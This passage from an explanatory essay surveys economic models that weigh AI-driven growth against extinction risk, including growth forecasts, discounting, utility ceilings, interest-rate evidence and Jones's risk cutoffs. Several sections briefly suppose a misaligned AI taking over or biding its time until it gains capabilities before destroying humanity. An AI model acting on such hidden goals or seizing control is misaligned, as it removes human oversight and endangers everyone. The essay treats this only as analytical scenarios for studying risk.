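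Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to these simulations and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation earlier than in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case.

### When machines can do everything

Growiec and Prettner study the opposite extreme, using a framework that Growiec developed with other co-authors. It divides all production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions and includes human thinking as well as computer programs. Hardware and software are complements because neither can produce anything without the other.

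Leaving out human physical labour and some constants, the framework reduces to

Y = F(K, S)

S = A × (h × N + c × K)

K is the stock of machines (including computers and robots), S is software, and A is technology. Human thinking is the number of people, N, times their average skill, h. Digital thinking is c × K, since more computers can run more programs. Human and digital thinking are added together to represent full automation, where programs can replace people in any cognitive task.

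Doubling the stock of machines doubles hardware and, once computers do nearly all the thinking, at least doubles software too. Doubling both inputs doubles output, so output becomes roughly proportional to the stock of machines and grows as fast as people or AI systems can build more of them. Without full automation, human and digital thinking are complements, so human thinking is the bottleneck, and adding computers cannot sustain growth unless technology also makes people more productive.

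Machines can sustain growth on their own without being perfect replacements for people if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is far enough above 1. How far depends on the rest of the model. In a model by Growiec, fully automating research alone is enough for a singularity, but only if ideas become harder to find much more slowly than Bloom and his co-authors estimate for the American economy.

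Proportional growth need not be fast. The stock of machines grows at the rate

investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti use an investment share of 20%, capital worth 2.5 years of output, and depreciation of 5% a year. Those values give a growth rate of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. For 25% growth, capital would have to be almost four times as productive as now, or one and a half times as productive if society invested half its output. Full automation would probably raise capital's productivity, because human work would no longer hold up the machines, but the framework does not predict by how much.

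The framework also assumes that nothing else runs short. Growiec and Prettner list energy, the electric grid, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation as possible constraints, but set them aside because investment can relieve or avoid some of them. The results depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose energy cost 5% of GDP, its supply could not grow, and it was as hard to replace as the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model. An unlimited supply of everything else would then raise output only 3.6-fold, the same ceiling as in the last column of the table.

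Full automation also has to include the decisions of managers, politicians and generals, so Growiec and Prettner link the fastest growth to an AI takeover.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that models like this depend on output rising in exact proportion to capital. If doubling the machines raised output by only 87%, a thousandfold increase in machines would halve output per machine, and growth that began at 25% a year would fall to about 10%. This is a serious objection to permanent growth of 25%, but the economy would be 500 times as large by then. New ideas could also offset the diminishing returns, although the think tank doubts that research findings would translate so directly into output.

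Its argument about demand is more relevant to a social planner, who values what people consume rather than the number of machines. Even very rich people have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. As manufactured goods become cheap, people also spend more of their income on services they want other people to provide, such as coffee poured by a barista instead of a machine. Output could then grow quickly while people's lives improved much more slowly.

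### Where the risk models get their growth rates

The models that weigh growth against extinction mostly assume their growth rates instead of deriving them from these theories. Jones assumes 10% a year, which would require research input to grow by at least 21.5% a year, five times its historical rate of 4.3%. At 21.5% a year, research input would multiply about 2,400-fold in 40 years. A workforce of AI systems might grow that fast, though no human workforce could.

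The fixed 10% rate is a simplification that makes the planner's choice easier to analyse. In his simulations with Tonetti, growth stays far below 10% for many decades in the slow case, while in the fast case it passes 10% during the 2030s and keeps rising.

Growiec and Prettner test growth rates from 5 to 40%, with a central range of 20 to 30% based on the history of computing hardware. They use the growth of general-purpose computing and robots, although the computing used to train leading AI models has recently grown much faster, because that faster growth reflects spending concentrated on one purpose. Hardware shortages could push the true rate below their range, and breakthroughs in energy or computing could push it above. They assume 1.75% growth in a world without an AI takeover, but note that ageing populations and harder research could make it slower.

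The lowest estimates come from economists who study the next ten years. Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, those estimates amount to productivity gains of about 1% and 7%.

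| Source | Growth with AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points a year extra, for a decade | Estimated productivity effects |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year extra, for a decade | Revision of Acemoglu's estimate |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | 2.5% by 2075 | Past automation in private business |
| Jones, updated fast case | 13% by 2040, still rising | Past automation in the computer industry |
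| Jones, risk model | 10% | Assumption |
| Growiec and Prettner | 5–40% | Past growth of computing hardware |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 | Forecast of earlier automation |

Some of these figures are compatible because they cover different periods. AI could add almost nothing to growth for ten years and still cause explosive growth later. But the lower figures are a problem for a planner who has to decide now. If growth stays near 2% for decades, most of the benefit comes late and is discounted, while the danger might come early.

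### What AI has changed in research so far

Much of the direct evidence comes from AI companies that study their own staff. Chan and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. In August 2026, AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March.

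The 26% is an estimate, for a single company, of β, the share of research tasks that AI does. If that work had become free, research output would have risen by only 14% with a σ of 0.3, or 35% with a σ of 0.5, according to the ceiling formula, plus whatever the researchers achieved with the time they saved. The speed of the change matters more, because if it continued, AI would take over about half of the remaining work each year, far more than the 13% needed for steady growth of 10%.

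That comparison applies only if the rest of science automates as quickly, which cannot be determined from the figure. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be easier to automate than most work because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. An AI agent can test a change to its own software quickly, whereas biologists may have to wait for slow, expensive experiments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents finished research tasks without help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that part of the increase may reflect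 changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

Progress is also uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Uneven progress creates bottlenecks if tasks are complements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes a similar concern at OpenAI that tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time. However, OpenAI cannot estimate σ from these success rates. It would have to measure how much total research output rises when agents speed up only some tasks.

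A survey at OpenAI comes closer to measuring total output. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its people achieves as much as the full team without agents, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. However, the researchers were answering a hypothetical question, they already depend on the tools, and three months is too short for teams to reorganise.

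Whether people remain essential depends on the hardest tasks, such as deciding what to study. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and AI use. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but abandoned them after trying them on poor data. They also stuck with unpromising approaches and left more than half the budget for AI use unspent.

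This is evidence that judgement was still a weak link for those agents. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. AI judgement may also be improving. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with an AI agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

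Data on computing are relevant to another part of the models, the growth of the machine stock K. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings, Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year. It rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This growth is far faster than the 20 to 30% in Growiec and Prettner's central range, but one company can grow that fast only by drawing resources from the rest of the economy. At the same pace, Anthropic's spending would exceed American GDP, about $30 trillion, in less than five years. Before then, growth in computing spending would have to slow towards that of the economy that pays for it, unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

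## How extinction enters the planner's objective

However fast AI makes an economy grow, nobody benefits from the growth after humanity has died out. The models build this into the planner's objective with one extra factor. Without any danger of extinction, total welfare is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt

where N(t) is the number of people in year t, c(t) is consumption per person, and u(c) is the utility one person gets from a year at that level of consumption. The integral adds up all future years, discounted at the rate ρ.

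To allow for extinction, the planner multiplies each year's welfare by M(t), the probability that humanity is still alive:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × M(t) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt

Here N(t) is the population if humanity survives. If it does not, the year adds zero.

### Why a hazard works like a higher discount rate

In the simplest case, the extinction hazard h is constant, and the probability of surviving to year t is M(t) = e^(−ht). With a hazard of 1% a year, humanity has a 67% chance of lasting 40 years and a 37% chance of lasting a century.

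Multiplying the discount factor e^(−ρt) by the survival probability e^(−ht) gives e^(−(ρ+h)t), so the hazard adds to the discount rate. If yearly welfare is constant and ρ is 1%, a hazard of 1% halves the value of the future, from 100 years' welfare to 50. At a ρ of 5%, the same hazard lowers it only from 20 years' welfare to about 17.

The discount rate ρ and the extinction hazard are interchangeable in the arithmetic, but the discount rate reflects an attitude to the future, while the hazard is a fact about the world that safety work might change. If ρ is 1% a year, halving a hazard of 1% a year raises the value of the future from 50 years' welfare to about 67.

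Ordinary deaths enter the objective in the same way as extinction. A person who faces a 1% yearly risk of dying from other causes and a 1% yearly risk of extinction survives t years with probability e^(−0.02t), and only the sum of the two risks matters. Jones therefore says that longer lives and lower extinction risk are in the same units, although he notes that many people consider extinction worse than an equal number of separate deaths.

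### When the danger arrives

M(t) can take other shapes, and each suits a different picture of how a misaligned AI would cause extinction.

If adopting the AI carries a one-off extinction probability, δ, the probability of survival drops to 1 − δ at adoption and stays at that level. The planner therefore multiplies the value of the whole future with AI by 1 − δ. This version suits an AI that has the wrong goals from the start and enough power to act on them immediately. Growiec and Prettner point out that alignment then has to succeed on the first attempt, because nobody can correct a mistake after a takeover. If alignment succeeds, this version includes no further extinction risk from the AI.

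A constant hazard rate h while the AI runs suits a system that people can still switch off but whose goals might change as it develops or learns facts. The probability of survival falls as e^(−ht) until society stops using the AI after T years, and then stays at e^(−hT). In Jones's simplest model, T instead measures how intensively society uses the AI, and all the growth and danger happen at once.

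A third form puts extinction at a known later date. The probability of survival stays at 1 until that date, then falls to 0 if the AI is certainly misaligned, or to somewhere between 0 and 1 if it only may be misaligned. This form suits an AI that leaves people alone until it gains some information or capability it lacks. Fixing the date lets the planner calculate how much the years before extinction are worth, although in reality nobody would know the date.

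The hazard can also rise with consumption or technology, as in Aschenbrenner's model. The probability of surviving to year t is then M(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the sum of the yearly hazards up to that point. This form suits a danger that grows as the economy runs more AI systems, or as their goals slowly drift from human interests.

These forms have different effects even when the overall chance of extinction is the same. Suppose humanity has a 33% chance of going extinct within 40 years and faces no extinction risk after that. The table shows how much of the future's value the planner loses if yearly welfare would otherwise be constant.

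| When the 33% risk arrives | Loss if ρ = 1% | Loss if ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All at adoption | 33% | 33% |
| Constant hazard for 40 years | 28% | 15% |
| Hazard growing by 5% a year for 40 years | 26% | 11% |
| All in year 40 | 22% | 4% |

At a discount rate of 5%, extinction in year 40 counts about a seventh as much as extinction today. A planner who discounts that heavily worries far less about an AI that turns on people later than about one that does so immediately, even if both are equally likely to kill everyone. Models in which all the risk occurs at adoption leave out this difference.

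### Why death counts as zero

Setting the utility of death to zero is a free choice, because utility has no natural starting point. But once death is zero, a life worth living must have positive utility, and the function that growth economists normally use does not ensure this. That function is

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where γ is risk aversion. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter. But with γ at 2 the function is −1/c, which is negative however rich people are, so a planner who used it would welcome extinction.

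Most growth models can ignore the problem. They compare futures in which the same people are alive, and adding a constant to everyone's utility changes none of those comparisons. When people might die out, the constant determines how much their survival is worth. Jones therefore adds one, ū:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

If γ is exactly 1, the second term becomes the natural logarithm of c.

The zero also means that the planner, whose objective covers only human welfare, places no value on anything after extinction, including whatever a surviving AI might do or experience.

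### The ceiling on utility

When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and rises towards zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards ū but never exceeds it. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling.

The next table measures consumption in multiples of the current American average. Each column sets ū so that a year at today's average is worth 6 units of utility, a value explained below. A small increase in consumption from today's level has the same value in all three columns.

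| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 times | 12.9 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ at 2, doubling consumption gives people half of all the utility they could ever gain from getting richer. A year of infinite consumption is worth only 14 months of life at today's average American consumption, so the planner cares little whether AI brings rapid growth or a singularity.

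The ceiling on utility is an assumption about incomes that nobody has ever had. One reason to accept it is that with an unbounded utility function, infinite consumption would justify any chance of extinction short of certainty, which Jones finds unappealing. But the assumption may be wrong, because growth brings new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones, so people who can already buy everything on sale today might still gain a great deal from something AI has yet to invent.

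### What a year of life is worth

The planner has to compare lost years of life with extra consumption, so the models express both in the same unit. A year of life provides utility u(c), and an extra dollar provides u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. Dividing the first by the second gives the value of the year in dollars. Dividing again by c gives v, the value of a life-year in years of current consumption:

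v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c)

For the function above, u′(c) is c^(−γ), so the bottom of the fraction is c^(1−γ). Dividing each part of u(c) by it gives

v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

If γ is 1, the bottom of the fraction is 1 and v(c) = ū + log c.

Economists estimate v from how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, or how much people spend on safety. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is a typical figure for the United States.

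Jones applies it to a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, which makes each year worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If consumption is measured in multiples of today's average, c is 1 and the formula reduces to v = ū + 1/(1−γ). When v is 6 and γ is 2, 6 = ū − 1, so ū is 7. With the same v, ū is 6.5 when γ is 3 and 6 when γ is 1.

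The value of a life-year and risk aversion together determine how much people could gain from unlimited wealth. If γ is above 1, infinite consumption raises yearly utility by a fraction

1/((γ−1) × v)

With γ at 2, this is 17% when v is 6, 33% when v is 3, and 8% when v is 12. Estimates of v could vary that much depending on the assumptions used to calculate it. Dividing $10 million by 40 assumes that a person today values all their remaining years equally. If people discount their own future by 3% a year, the same $10 million implies about $430,000 for the current year, and v is nearly 11.

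As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them. If γ is 1, v rises slowly. If γ is 2, it rises almost in proportion to consumption, so doubling consumption raises v from 6 to 13, and a tenfold increase raises it from 6 to 69.

The formula works much less well for poor people. With γ at 2 and ū at 7, utility falls below zero when consumption is less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. With γ at 3, the threshold is about $11,100. A planner using these values would conclude that a great many people alive today would be better off dead, which is absurd. The function is more plausible for incomes at or above the American average, the range that matters most when the models are used to estimate what Americans would gain from AI.

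Focusing on the American average also understates how much growth could help poorer people. With γ at 2, someone who consumes $10,000 a year has a yearly utility of 3. Reaching the ceiling of 7 would more than double that person's utility, while the average American's would rise by 17%.

### What interest rates reveal about growth and extinction

The planner is imaginary, but real people make a similar calculation when they decide how much to save. Someone who lends money for a year gives up consumption now in exchange for more later. They may be impatient, they may not survive to spend the money, and if they expect to be richer, extra money will mean less to them. The interest rate has to compensate for all of this. In the simplest model, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

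r = ρ + h + γg

where g is the growth rate of consumption. Economists call this the Ramsey rule, usually without the hazard. If ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and growth is 2%, the real interest rate is 5%. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 21%, and an extinction hazard of 1% would raise it from 5% to 6%.

The constant ū does not appear in this equation because it has no effect on the value of an extra dollar. Bond prices might therefore contain information about growth or extinction, but they cannot show how much people value being alive. They also cannot distinguish expected growth from extinction risk, because with γ at 2, a hazard of 1% raises interest rates by exactly as much as half a percentage point of extra growth.

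In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using this relationship to forecast AI. They considered an aligned AI that raises world growth above 30% a year and a misaligned AI that causes extinction. If investors expected either one soon, they would save less, and long-term real interest rates would be very high. In the original version of the argument, from January 2023, Chow and colleagues observed that rates for 30 to 50 years ahead were low and concluded that either such an AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

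The test works only if expected growth affects interest rates in practice, and several earlier studies had found little or no connection. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, which measure real rates directly, and professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries. In these data, higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), the latest version of Chow and colleagues' paper, from June 2026, reaches the same result for medium-term rates, using both expected and actual growth. It also shows that uncertainty about future consumption can lower rates, because people save more to guard against bad outcomes.

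The best evidence on how fear of extinction affects saving comes from the Cold War. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares 20 rich countries from 1981 to 1984. The private saving rate was about 4 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 points higher. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* uses American telephone surveys from 1990 and finds that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to save. Both results fit the theory, but they are correlations, and fearful people or countries may differ in other ways that affect saving.

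In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says the American 30-year real interest rate was 2.75% in March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He takes this as evidence that investors do not confidently expect 30% growth in the next decade or two, but says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect 5% growth.

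The test is even less informative about moderate extinction risks. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years is a hazard of about 0.35% a year and would raise the 30-year rate by only about 0.35 percentage points. A one-in-three chance would add less than 1.4 points. Ordinary economic changes can easily hide movements of that size. Estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have risen by about one point since 2020, and economists have not found a convincing explanation.

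The timing of the rise in the long-run real rate (r*) does not fit AI as the cause, though AI is an obvious candidate. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four estimates of r* over the three-day periods around major AI releases. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points.

Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and also found that long-term government bond yields fell. At some maturities the average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

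Under the Ramsey rule, this means that good news about AI made investors expect less growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because a change in growth has twice the effect on interest rates. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance would have fallen by almost 3 points, so investors would need to have started with a very high estimate. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

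The main objection to reading investors' beliefs about AI from bond yields is that the Ramsey rule treats the economy as one average person. If AI makes shareholders much richer while wages fall, average consumption can grow quickly even as many people expect to become poorer. Those people want to save, and they may prefer safe government bonds. In that case, g in the equation should be the consumption growth that bond buyers expect for themselves.

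Maresca (2026) develops this argument in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In the main simulation, AI that can do most human work raises economic growth from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. Interest rates could therefore be low during a growth explosion, even though Chow and colleagues took low rates as evidence against a coming one.

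Yields could fall on good news for other reasons too. Rich households save more of their income, so if AI makes them richer, demand for safe investments would rise. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth would make American government debt safer, which would lower its yield directly. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this, because the price of insurance against a government default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

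New goods complicate both the interest-rate test and the ceiling on utility. If AI keeps inventing things worth buying, extra money may remain valuable as people get richer, and they will have less reason to stop saving. A commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts that this weakens the test, but expects most investors who foresee an AI boom to value extra money less once they are rich. On that view, low interest rates are still some evidence that most investors do not expect such a boom soon.

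## Jones's models: when to use a dangerous AI

Jones combines the probability of survival with the value of a life-year in two models. In the first, a planner chooses how long to run an AI whose danger builds up with use. In the second, the planner either adopts the AI and accepts a one-time risk of extinction, or never uses it.

### How far to run the AI

Suppose society uses the AI for T periods. Consumption per person grows at rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀ × e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hT). All the growth and danger occur at once, and survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. T therefore measures how intensively society uses the AI. In its notes on a lecture by Jones, however, Markus Academy (2023), an online economics series at Princeton, suggests thinking of T as years of use.

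A constant yearly utility has a discounted total of u(c)/ρ per person, so expected welfare is

W = e^(−hT) × N × u(c)/ρ

One more period of use kills everyone with probability h, which costs each person h × u(c) of utility a year on average. It also raises consumption by g × c, which is worth g × c × u′(c). The population N and the factor 1/ρ multiply both sides equally and cancel. Dividing by c × u′(c) turns the cost into h × v(c), where v is the value of a life-year in years of current consumption. The planner should therefore keep going while

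h × v(c) < g

and stop at the consumption level c* where

v(c*) = g/h

When a life-year is worth six years of consumption (v = 6), a 1% chance of death is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so 10% growth is worth the risk. But v rises as people get richer, and once it reaches 10, the same 1% chance of death fully offsets the benefit of the growth.

Jones sets g at 10%, today's v at 6 and h at 1%. If γ is 1, v is 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, after consumption has risen 55-fold over 40 periods of use. The chance of surviving all 40 periods is e^(−0.4), or 67%. If γ is 2, v is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when c is only 11/7, or 1.57. The last column of the table compares expected welfare with welfare if the AI is never used.

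| γ | Periods of use | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk | Gain in expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 12% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0.7% |

If h is 2% instead, the planner never starts using the AI, whatever the value of γ. The risk in the first period would be equivalent to losing 2% × 6, or 12%, of consumption, which is more than the 10% gained from growth.

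### What survives if the hazard is made up

Jones says that the 1% and 2% hazards are "completely made up", and that the real uncertainty surely includes both. With g at 10% and v at 6, the planner starts the AI only if the hazard is below 1.67%. Nobody can estimate the danger of a future AI precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that threshold. The table therefore can't be used to decide how long to run an AI, and the one-in-three gamble is not an estimate of a risk worth taking.

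Suppose a planner with γ = 1 expects a hazard of 1% and runs the AI for 40 periods. If the hazard is actually 2%, the chance of survival is 45%, and expected welfare is 25% lower than if the planner had never used the AI.

The contrast between the rows is more robust. With γ at 1, the total risk that the planner accepts is

1 − e^(−(1 − 6h/g))

At a hazard of 1.5%, the accepted risk is about 10%. At 0.5% it is 50%, because the planner then runs the AI for 140 periods, and as the hazard approaches zero it approaches 63%. This planner accepts more total risk when the AI is less dangerous, because the AI is worth running for much longer. With γ at 2, the accepted risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the hazard and the growth rate. So the finding that bounded utility makes the planner cautious doesn't depend on the invented numbers, although it does depend on setting v to 6.

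Underestimating γ also reduces welfare more than overestimating it. If γ is really 2 and the planner runs the AI for 40 periods, expected welfare is 23% below the best achievable. If γ is really 1 and the planner stops after 4.5 periods, the shortfall is 8%. In this example, a planner who is unsure about γ has a reason to lean towards the shorter run.

### Who would take the gamble

The stopping rule sets a target level of consumption. With γ at 2 and a hazard of 1%, the target is about $63,000 a year for everyone, so people who already consume more than that would not want to use the AI. With a hazard of 2%, the target falls to about $34,000. The average American, who consumes $40,000, would refuse to use the AI, but someone who consumes $20,000 would want to use it for 5.4 periods and accept a 10% chance of extinction.

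For this reason, Jones expects people in poor countries, and poorer people in rich ones, to be more willing to gamble. But the utility function becomes unreliable at low incomes. Jones notes that v should probably never fall below 1, since people would give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume. When γ is 2, however, v is less than 1 at incomes below about $11,400.

People differ in their attitudes to risk as well as their incomes. *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Gilson, 2024) quotes Jones's concern that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. An entrepreneur with a γ of 1 could rationally accept a one-in-three risk of extinction, while customers and neighbours with a γ of 2 would want to stop at 4%. All of them would be exposed to the same risk, and none could opt out.

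### What happens without the AI

The 33% figure also depends on the model's assumption that the economy doesn't grow at all without AI. Tom Houlden's 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post, *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, extended Jones's model by letting the economy grow by 2% a year after society switches the AI off, and by spreading both growth and danger over time. In the case that changed most, with γ at 1.01, a hazard of 1% and 10% growth under AI, the best length of time to use the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

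With γ at exactly 1, the new stopping rule is short enough to write down. If g₀ is growth without AI, the planner stops when

v(c*) = (g − g₀)/h − g₀/ρ

The first term is smaller than before because the AI adds only 8 points of growth. The second reflects the future growth that extinction would destroy. At a discount rate of 5%, the right side is 8 − 0.4, or 7.6, so the planner runs the AI for 16 years and accepts a 15% risk of extinction. At a discount rate of 1%, the right side is 8 − 2, or 6, which equals today's v, so the planner doesn't start the AI. Including ordinary growth of 2% therefore roughly halves the risk the planner accepts, or eliminates it if the planner is patient.

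### A single yes-or-no decision

In the second model, Jones avoids choosing a hazard. Adopting the AI carries a one-off extinction probability, δ, and the planner asks how large it could be before adoption stopped being worthwhile. Adoption is better if

(1 − δ) × U(AI) > U(no AI)

where U is the total discounted welfare of a world that survives. The risk cutoff is the value of δ that makes the two sides equal:

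δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI)

This version allows for growth with and without AI, and for births and deaths. If b is the birth rate and m is the yearly rate of ordinary deaths, population grows at b − m, and the effective discount rate is

d = ρ − b + m

Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%, so d is 2%. A constant 1% death rate means a life expectancy of 100 years. For γ above 1, with today's consumption as the unit, total welfare per person alive today is

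U = ū/d − 1/((γ−1) × (d + (γ−1)g))

The first term is the value of living at the utility ceiling, ū, from today onwards. The second term subtracts the value people lose while they are below the ceiling, and faster growth reduces this loss.

When γ is 2, ū is 7. Without AI, growth is 2% and U is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, growth is 10% and U is 350 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

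Jones repeats the calculation for an immediate singularity, where consumption becomes infinite on the day of adoption, and for an AI that also halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones uses γ = 1.01 rather than 1 in the top row because the formula divides by γ − 1. This gives utility a ceiling of 106 units, compared with 6 today. If γ were exactly 1, there would be no ceiling, and the cutoff for a singularity would rise from 93% to 100%.

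The cutoffs in the first column measure something different from the earlier model's 33%, 4% and 2%, although the numbers are similar and Jones treats them as confirmation. A cutoff is the break-even risk, at which using the AI is no better than refusing it. The earlier figures are risks that leave the planner better off, and they would change with the hazard. For the 55-fold rise in consumption in the first model, the break-even risk would be 40%.

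### Why infinite consumption adds so little

For a singularity with no effect on deaths, the cutoff for γ above 1 is the product of two fractions:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × d/(d + (γ−1)g₀)

The first is the share of the utility ceiling that people have not yet reached. With γ at 2 and v at 6, this share is one seventh, because utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7. The second is the share of that gap that would remain, over the discounted future, if the economy kept growing at its normal rate. With d and g₀ both at 2%, ordinary growth closes half of the gap, so the cutoff is half of one seventh, or 7.1%.

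Jones told Gilson that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity". This is a slight exaggeration, since in the model 10% growth provides two thirds of the welfare gain from a singularity when γ is 2, and almost three quarters when γ is 3. The share is this high because growth of 10% closes the gap to the ceiling on utility quickly, halving it in only seven years when γ is 2.

Because of the second fraction, the forecast for growth without AI also matters. Semi-endogenous growth theory suggests that 2% growth may not last. If growth without AI were 0.5%, the singularity cutoff for γ at 2 would rise from 7.1% to 11.4%, and if the economy stagnated, it would be 14.3%. A planner who expects growth from ordinary research to slow should accept more risk from AI, though still far less than one in three.

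### Longer lives

The cutoff is much higher if the AI also saves lives. An AI that can raise growth to 10% might well cure cancer and heart disease, so Jones considers a fall in the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. This lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, U rises to 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, and the cutoff becomes 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

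The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the gains from living longer. Unlimited wealth would add one unit to an average American's yearly utility, while each additional year of life would add six units. In the 2025 talk, Jones said people don't need a fourth flat-screen television but do need more years to enjoy the living standards they already have.

Nearly all of the 29% comes from longevity. If the AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be about 26%, more than three times the cutoff for infinite consumption alone. Even cutting the death rate by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would raise the cutoff for 10% growth from 4.9% to 9.7%. How much a powerful AI would lengthen lives therefore matters more to this planner than how fast it would make the economy grow.

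These cutoffs are based on the assumption that extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths, and Jones notes that they could be lower for people who reject this. Someone who thinks extinction destroys something beyond the lives lost would consider it worse than the same number of deaths from heart disease.

### How patience changes the answer

If the AI doesn't affect deaths, a planner who cares more about the distant future is more careful with that future. As d falls towards zero, so do the second fraction in the singularity formula and the cutoff. With γ at 2, the cutoff is 7.1% when d is 2% and 0.7% when d is 0.1%.

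Jones's explanation is that an endless future is at stake, while even a singularity brings only a finite benefit. The explanation also depends on ordinary growth. An economy growing at 2% will eventually get close to the utility ceiling without AI, so the AI only gets it there sooner, and a patient planner puts little value on that. If there were no growth without AI, g₀ would be zero, the second fraction would equal 1, and the cutoff would stay at 14.3% however patient the planner was. The first model assumes no growth without AI, which is why the discount rate drops out of it.

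If the AI halves deaths, patience has the opposite effect. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which means that the birth rate exceeds the planner's discount rate. The effective discount rate is then 0.55% without AI and only 0.05% with it. These are the cutoffs for a singularity:

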